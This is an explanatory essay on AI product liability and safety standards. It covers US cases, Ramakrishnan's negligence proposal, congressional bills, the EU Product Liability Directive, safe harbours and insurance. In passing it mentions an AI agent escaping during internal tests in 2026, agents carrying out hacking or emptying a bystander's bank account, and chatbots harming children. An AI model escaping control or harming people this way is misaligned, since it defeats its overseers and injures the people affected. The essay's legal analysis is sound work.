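| Can a later standard prove what companies knew earlier? | A 1975 standard couldn't by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 | A new test with a kneeling dummy wouldn't show that makers already knew of the problem |
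| Can a later standard prove that a safer design was possible? | Yes, in a case about a lifting platform | The new test could still show that a better brake was feasible |
| Can a maker use a standard written for users? | No, because jurors might have thought that a hammer standard bound the user | Advice against kneeling in aisles might not reach the jury |
| Does an expert have to apply the standard? | A court excluded an expert who listed standards but never used them | The worker's expert must explain what the 93 stops reveal about this brake |

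Compliance seems to help more against punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In a real forklift case, *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a court rejected a punitive damages claim because the truck complied with industry and workplace standards. The invented maker would be in a much worse position if its own records showed seven failures and a decision to sell the brake anyway.

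The survey covers only reported decisions, so it misses most settlements and many jury verdicts. Hurwitz and Lu say the sample is neither comprehensive nor suitable for econometric analysis, and their phrase "almost never" is not a measured rate. They also had ChatGPT look for patterns in their case summaries and write a first draft of the survey, which Hurwitz then revised. At least one footnote merges two unrelated cases into one that doesn't exist, so a lawyer should check any case before citing it. The survey's main conclusion is probably sound, because it agrees with both *The T.J. Hooper* and the *Restatement*.

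### Is an AI system a product?

The forklift is clearly a product, and the brake's software is part of it. It is less clear whether software on its own is a product, and this affects whether a victim can use strict product liability. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under the state's law.

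*Garcia v. Character Technologies* pointed the other way. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She distinguished the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, from the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as an example of courts beginning to treat AI systems as products.

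This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Hurwitz and Lu expect such settlements to slow the development of the law, although companies may still change their products to avoid further lawsuits. Existing standards would also have given a jury little help in this case, because when Garcia's son was using the app, there was no settled standard for how a companion chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

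*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a jury. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, a standard that defines levels of driving automation, to show that its system was Level 2 and needed constant supervision. The plaintiffs objected, but the judge allowed it.

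In August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay more than $240 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't mean the jury rejected SAE J3016, because that standard defines "Level 2" but doesn't cover whether a Level 2 system is safe, or whether a name like "Autopilot" encourages drivers to trust it too much.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

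Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence should be the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models. Negligence can cover harm from a stolen model or from an agent that escapes during internal tests, as happened in the summer of 2026. Product liability fits these cases badly because it focuses on things that companies sell to consumers.

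He also thinks negligence takes better account of a model's benefits to society. A developer doesn't receive all of those benefits, so making it pay for every harm, including harm from misuse by strangers, could discourage useful work. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

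Negligence is hard for victims to prove because they have to show what the developer did wrong. Few outsiders understand how the most advanced models work, and many of these experts have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. If a victim shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He suggests two possible tests for a malfunction: whether the behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

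His proposal is about general-purpose models, but the forklift shows how such a rule could work. People expect an emergency brake to stop for a person in plain view, so the worker could get to a jury without hiring an expert to explain why the software mistook him for a box. The maker could still present its test results and argue that it had been careful.

A standard that requires a brake to make 99 stops out of 100 allows for some failures, so a single failure doesn't prove that the maker was careless. However, the worker could point out that the test never measured how often the brake misses people who are kneeling. The malfunction rule leaves this dispute to the jury, which seems fair because the maker has most of the relevant data.

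Existing negligence law also leaves some victims without a remedy. It generally doesn't cover purely financial losses or emotional distress. If an AI agent defrauded a stranger, its developer might owe the victim nothing, even if the developer had carelessly failed to test for this. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them.

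He doesn't think lawsuits are enough, though. The threat of being sued may discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing risks.

### Liability bills in Congress

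Several federal proposals would change these rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers in federal court. Victims could seek compensation for emotional distress and for damage to their finances or reputation, which would fill some of the gaps Ramakrishnan describes.

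The bill treats standards much as section 4 of the *Restatement* does. An AI system that violates a safety statute or regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Compliance would be relevant but not conclusive. The bill doesn't mention voluntary standards. It would also let a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which resembles the malfunction rule.

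The bill's compliance provisions apply to claims about careless design and inadequate warnings. The bill also creates strict liability for systems in an unreasonably dangerous condition, but it doesn't specify how compliance counts in those cases. If Congress passed it in this form, courts might repeat the disagreement between Pennsylvania and other states.

The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill. States could keep stronger protections. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to take away users' rights under the bill.

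Two other proposals concentrate on AI agents:

- **The CLAIM Act** is a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **The Hawley-Murphy bill** would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October. Hawley said beforehand that it would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users.

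Neither would be likely to help the forklift worker, who isn't the victim of hacking or of an AI agent in the usual sense. The Hawley-Murphy bill could still make standards more valuable to developers. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known and serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A developer that had followed a good standard for isolating its agents would have a strong defense against a claim of recklessness, much as Crown Equipment had against the claim for punitive damages.

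A separate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

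### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 doesn't require victims to prove carelessness. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and replaces a 1985 directive that still covers older products. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

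Countries have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, the worker generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. A national court would instead have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it could, and the worker might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the relevant safety requirements. Meeting a standard can therefore support the maker's case, but a forklift that satisfies every legal requirement may still be defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

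If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to do so. This item on the list of circumstances is especially bad for the forklift maker, because an emergency brake exists to prevent exactly this injury. The maker might reply that its manual described the brake as an aid that could miss people who were kneeling. That could lower expectations somewhat, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

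Under Article 9, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and training data, once the worker has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. If the maker's engineers had tested the brake with a kneeling dummy and it had failed to respond, the worker could find that out. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. American litigants already have broad rights of this kind, but in many European countries this will be a large change.

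**Article 10** leaves the worker with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it eases that burden through several presumptions:

| What the worker shows | Does the court presume a defect? |
|---|---|
| The brake breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury | Yes |
| The brake stopped only 93 times, so it fails the voluntary standard | Not for that reason alone |
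| The maker fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered | Yes |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the injury | Yes |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | Yes |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. If the worker has established a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

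The first two rows differ because a maker may meet the mandatory requirements without following a standard. A maker whose brake fails the 99-stop test loses one way of proving that the brake is safe, but the brake may still be legal.

The worker can still use the 93 stops as evidence of such a breach. EU machinery law requires control systems to be safe and reliable, and a fault in their hardware or software must not create a hazard. A camera that stops working clearly has a fault, but it is less clear whether one that works as designed but misinterprets an image does. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 should make such a breach easier to prove.

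If the brake met the standard, the worker can't use the result to show a breach. He could still argue that failing to stop for a person in plain view is an obvious malfunction. Or he could argue that the software is too complex for him to prove a defect in the usual way, and that a defect is likely. The results with a standing dummy would do little to rebut either argument.

One of the maker's defences under Article 11 is that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. This would help only if the law had forced the maker to build the brake in the defective way, so choosing to follow a voluntary standard isn't enough.

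Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The forklift maker would struggle to use it, since anybody could have tested the brake with a kneeling dummy. The defence may matter more for a general-purpose model that develops a behaviour its developer had no known way to detect. Countries can exclude this defence in certain circumstances.

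Makers can normally avoid liability for a defect that probably arose after the sale. That defence isn't available if the defect came from software or updates under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an update in March made the brake miss kneeling people it had recognised in January, the maker would remain responsible, and a test certificate from January would be of little help.

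### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI's harmful output.

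The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that it overlapped with the Product Liability Directive and would add to companies' legal burdens. The forklift worker loses little, because that directive already gives him disclosure of evidence and several presumptions against the maker.

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data, but not a lost job or discrimination. An applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejected therefore has to rely on national law and on EU rules on discrimination and data protection. If the program's maker had followed the harmonised standards for the AI Act, courts in different countries could give that compliance different weight as evidence.

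## Should meeting a standard protect a company from being sued?

Legislatures can change how courts treat compliance with a standard, and several have considered letting it protect companies from liability. There is a reasonable case for limited protection, especially against punitive damages. Full immunity is much harder to justify while so few AI standards specify a result that the product must achieve.

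### Four designs

The forklift whose emergency brake passed its test but missed a kneeling worker shows how the options differ:

| Design | What it means for the worker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | He must prove his case, but the jury may never hear that the brake passed | Pennsylvania, for design defects |
| Compliance as evidence | The jury weighs the test results with everything else | Most American states |
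| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the maker was careful unless he proves otherwise | A 2025 version of a California bill |
| Full immunity | He loses even if he can prove the maker was careless | Another 2025 version of the same bill |

The presumption may add less than it seems to, because an American worker who sues for negligence must already prove that the maker was careless. It matters much only if the law also demands stronger evidence than usual, or lets a judge end the case before it reaches a jury.

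Some laws instead use an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the company proves that it followed the standard. This is close to immunity, except that the company bears the burden of proof.

### What the states have done

Texas's AI act gives an affirmative defence to companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar document, as Fryc reports. The act mostly bans deliberate misconduct, such as developing AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. The defence therefore doesn't stop an injured person from suing under ordinary liability law.

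Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence against the state's attorney general, but it never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and has no such defence. Complying with it "does not constitute a defense" to breaking any other law, and victims keep their existing rights under product liability law.

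*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argues that companies lose less than they might think. The old act required "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, so a company couldn't be sure it had done enough. The new one mostly requires specific steps, such as explaining an adverse decision within 30 days. A company can check whether it has taken these steps, so it has less need for a defence. But injury law will always depend partly on what is reasonable, so companies will probably keep asking for protection from injury claims.

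Bills in Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H 792) would go further and protect companies from product liability lawsuits. All four were pending when Fryc surveyed them in spring 2026. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. A deployer would only need a risk management framework that draws on outside standards.

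None of these conditions sets a minimum level of safety that a product must reach. Suppose a toymaker's testers find that its talking bear tells children where to find knives. The company adds a filter that works in short chats but not in long ones, and it reports the problem and the filter's limits to the state. If a child then gets hurt after an hour-long chat with the bear, the company might still qualify for protection.

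Washington's HB 2157, also pending at the time, would presume that a company following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 complies with the bill itself. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that neither document was written for a particular law, as the EU's harmonised standards are. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that instead requires annual independent audits of major developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

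California's SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits before it became law. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). BillTrack50 describes a 2025 version with only a rebuttable presumption that developers had taken reasonable care, and reports that a committee held the bill back that May. The act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 creates a framework for independent verifiers, and StateScoop's account of it mentions no such protection.

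States have more experience with safe harbours for data breaches. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defence to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Connecticut's 2021 law blocks only punitive damages.

### Why use both regulation and liability?

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when a company knows more about its risks than a regulator does, because the company can choose the precautions that suit its product. It is also cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after something goes wrong. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

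Suppose a company already meets the standard for its AI product, which has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm. An extra precaution would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 1%. It would therefore reduce the expected harm by $1 million, so society would gain from it. Whether the company buys it depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for:

| Company's position | Expected saving from the precaution | Does it pay $300,000? |
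|---|---|---|
| Liable for everything and able to pay | $1 million | Yes |
| Immune because it meets the standard | Nothing | No |
| Liable, but with only $20 million to lose | $200,000 | No |
| Liable, but victims win only one case in four | $250,000 | No |

The precaution would pay for itself only if a company had at least $30 million to lose. Removing immunity therefore wouldn't be enough to make the company with $20 million take the precaution, and only a binding standard that required it would.

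The table assumes strict liability. Negligence law can give a small company a stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the precaution as part of reasonable care, the company with $20 million would avoid an expected loss of $400,000 by spending $300,000. The company with $10 million would avoid an expected loss of only $200,000, so it still wouldn't pay for the precaution.

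A regulator could require the precaution from every company, but that would sometimes waste money. If a competitor's product were ten times safer, the same precaution would prevent only $100,000 of expected harm. Shavell's solution is to set a minimum that makes sense for nearly all companies and let liability give the riskier ones a reason to do more. In a related model, he found that the best minimum is lower when liability also applies than when regulation is used alone. This depends on companies remaining liable after they meet the minimum.

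Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the same reasoning applies to the most advanced AI models. If they could have only regulation or liability, they would choose regulation, partly because victims may never learn that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses a model to steal their bank details.

They add that liability relies on each company's own estimate of its risks. If the company in the example wrongly thought its product was ten times safer than it was, it would expect the precaution to save only $100,000 and wouldn't buy it. The most overconfident companies could then release the most dangerous products.

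### The case for protection

The first benefit of a safe harbour is that a developer could find out before releasing a product whether it had done enough, instead of waiting years for a jury to decide. This could matter most to small companies, which might not survive a lawsuit even if they won.

Protection would also give companies a reason to adopt standards. Marchant (2025) reports in *Swords and Shields* that no maker of driverless cars had publicly committed to any of the main private safety standards for them, although the makers' own experts had helped write those standards. Adopting a standard plug benefits a company by making its products work with everyone else's, but following a safety standard costs money and creates promises that a lawyer can later use against the company.

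A standard might also make jury verdicts less erratic by giving jurors something more objective to compare a product with. Marchant, a law professor, warns that jurors fear unfamiliar technologies and are especially harsh when a product that was supposed to keep people safe hurts someone. They could therefore punish the maker of a driverless car more heavily for the few crashes it causes, even if it prevents many. The argument is plausible, but so few AI injury cases have reached a jury that nobody knows how erratic the verdicts would be.

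### The case against

Current AI standards are a weak basis for immunity from lawsuits. Immunity for following ISO/IEC 42001, for example, could protect a company whose product had never passed a demanding test.

Companies would also have less reason to exceed the standard, as the immune company in the example shows. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this could stop safety practice from improving across the industry. Committees usually learn what to put in the next version of a standard from companies that have tried something better. If no company has a reason to experiment, the next version may not improve much.

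Finally, if immunity prevents the forklift worker from suing the maker, he, his insurer or the taxpayer has to bear any costs that workers' compensation doesn't cover. When Congress limited lawsuits against the makers of childhood vaccines in 1986, it also created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault, paid for by a small tax on each dose. The vaccines also have to pass clinical trials before sale, which is a much more demanding test than any AI standard now contains.

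A legislature could instead offer narrower protection where liability undermines safety, for example by discouraging developers from investigating risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or counting it as evidence of care when they do. Victims could still sue, but companies would have less reason to avoid looking for risks.

### A partial shield for driverless cars

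Marchant proposes a middle position for driverless cars. Following private safety standards would count in a maker's favour but not guarantee that it wins a lawsuit, and ignoring them would count against it. He wants courts to admit evidence of whether a maker followed the standards, and legislatures to recognise the importance of that evidence. Marchant chairs a committee that writes an AI governance standard, so he has some stake in standards being influential.

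Meeting a standard would protect a company most against punitive damages, because a company that has followed the best available standard usually has a good argument that it wasn't reckless or malicious. Courts have still allowed punitive damages when a company knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it, or resisted a safer design purely to save money. Marchant would keep those exceptions.

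Shielding companies only from punitive damages would avoid much of the conflict between companies and victims. Punitive damages come on top of compensation, so an injured person could still recover medical costs and lost wages. The protection would still be worth a lot to companies, because punitive damages can be the largest part of an award, as they were in the Autopilot verdict against Tesla.

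But the merit of the proposal depends on what the standards require. UL 4600 requires a well-supported safety case but sets no maximum crash rate. Following it shows that a maker thought carefully about the dangers. That is evidence that the maker wasn't reckless, but much weaker evidence that the car was safe.

Marchant lists several other problems:

- **Several standards apply at once.** He counts five main ones for driverless cars, each covering a different part of the problem. A court would have to decide how much credit to give a maker that followed only three.
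- **Jurors can't easily check compliance.** The standards are long and technical, and in mid-2025 none of them had third-party certification.
- **Industry experts write most of the text.** Other groups can take part, and a victim's lawyer can argue that a standard is too lenient, but the lawyer may first have to buy a copy.

Marchant expects a victim's lawyer to argue that the maker ignored standards its competitors followed. That argument doesn't work if no competitor follows them, so the first company to commit would make the others more vulnerable to it. This may be one reason none has committed.

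### Voluntary standards for frontier developers

A 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, proposed stronger protection for AI developers. The companies themselves, or a standards body without regulatory powers, would define best practices for security and risk reduction. A developer that met them would have an "effective safe harbor" from liability, but one that had a better idea could ignore them and rely on its insurance.

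The essay argues that AI companies underestimate their legal exposure. Software makers have long avoided most liability, partly through contracts that disclaim it, but courts could change that without new legislation, much as they did for physical products in the twentieth century. A safe harbour would then be a compromise in which developers accept some obligations in exchange for predictable limits on lawsuits.

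Critics replied that companies with a financial interest in weak rules shouldn't get the final say on what counts as careful. They preferred existing law, which lets a jury decide that an industry's practice was inadequate. They also stressed that while a business buying an AI agent can negotiate over who pays if it fails, a bystander whose bank account the agent empties never agreed to any terms. The developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than the bystander can.

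The author answered that juries are poorly placed to judge highly technical questions and that research casts doubt on whether lawsuits make companies safer. Both points have some merit, but they support better standards and regulation more than immunity. Even if lawsuits have little effect on safety, they still compensate people.

The two sides disagree less about a version with public oversight. The same essay suggested that developers could accept a central regulator, either an agency or a private body, in exchange for complete or partial protection from lawsuits. That would answer part of the objection about self-interest, provided the companies didn't control the regulator. Injured bystanders would still need some way to get compensation.

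The essay also sketched a system in which AI agents would negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with terms for compensating third parties. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. The essay conceded that the system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes.

### Insurers as enforcers

An insurer can enforce a standard by charging more to companies that don't follow it, refusing to cover certain harms, or refusing to insure those companies at all. Fire insurers helped make electrical testing normal this way. More recently, many cyber insurers have required customers to use multi-factor login, which means giving a second proof of identity besides a password.

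Insurance could also solve the problem of the company with only $20 million to lose. If the law required it to buy $100 million of cover, its insurer would face expected claims of $2 million without the extra precaution and $1 million with it. The insurer could cut the premium by up to $1 million if the company took the precaution, and the company would spend $300,000 to get the discount. Without such a law, a company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay anyway.

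This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution reduces the risk. Insurers have good evidence for some driverless cars. Marchant cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles over 25 million miles. Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers normally cap what they pay, and that some researchers think insurers' ability to monitor customers is overstated. They also say the largest AI risks may be impossible to insure.

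So far, some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes model policies that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI from a standard business liability policy. An exclusion like this may discourage a shop from using a chatbot, but it doesn't encourage safer chatbots, because the shop loses its cover whether or not the chatbot meets a standard.

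Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if a model performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to using insurance to enforce an AI standard. It wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines insurance with audits against that standard.

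A company that both certifies and insures AI products has a reason to make its test demanding, since a weak test would lead to more claims. A certifier that only collects fees doesn't have that reason. The incentive is weaker if another insurer carries most of the risk.

Insurers probably have less influence over the largest developers, which can pay many claims themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only three accidents like the one in the example.
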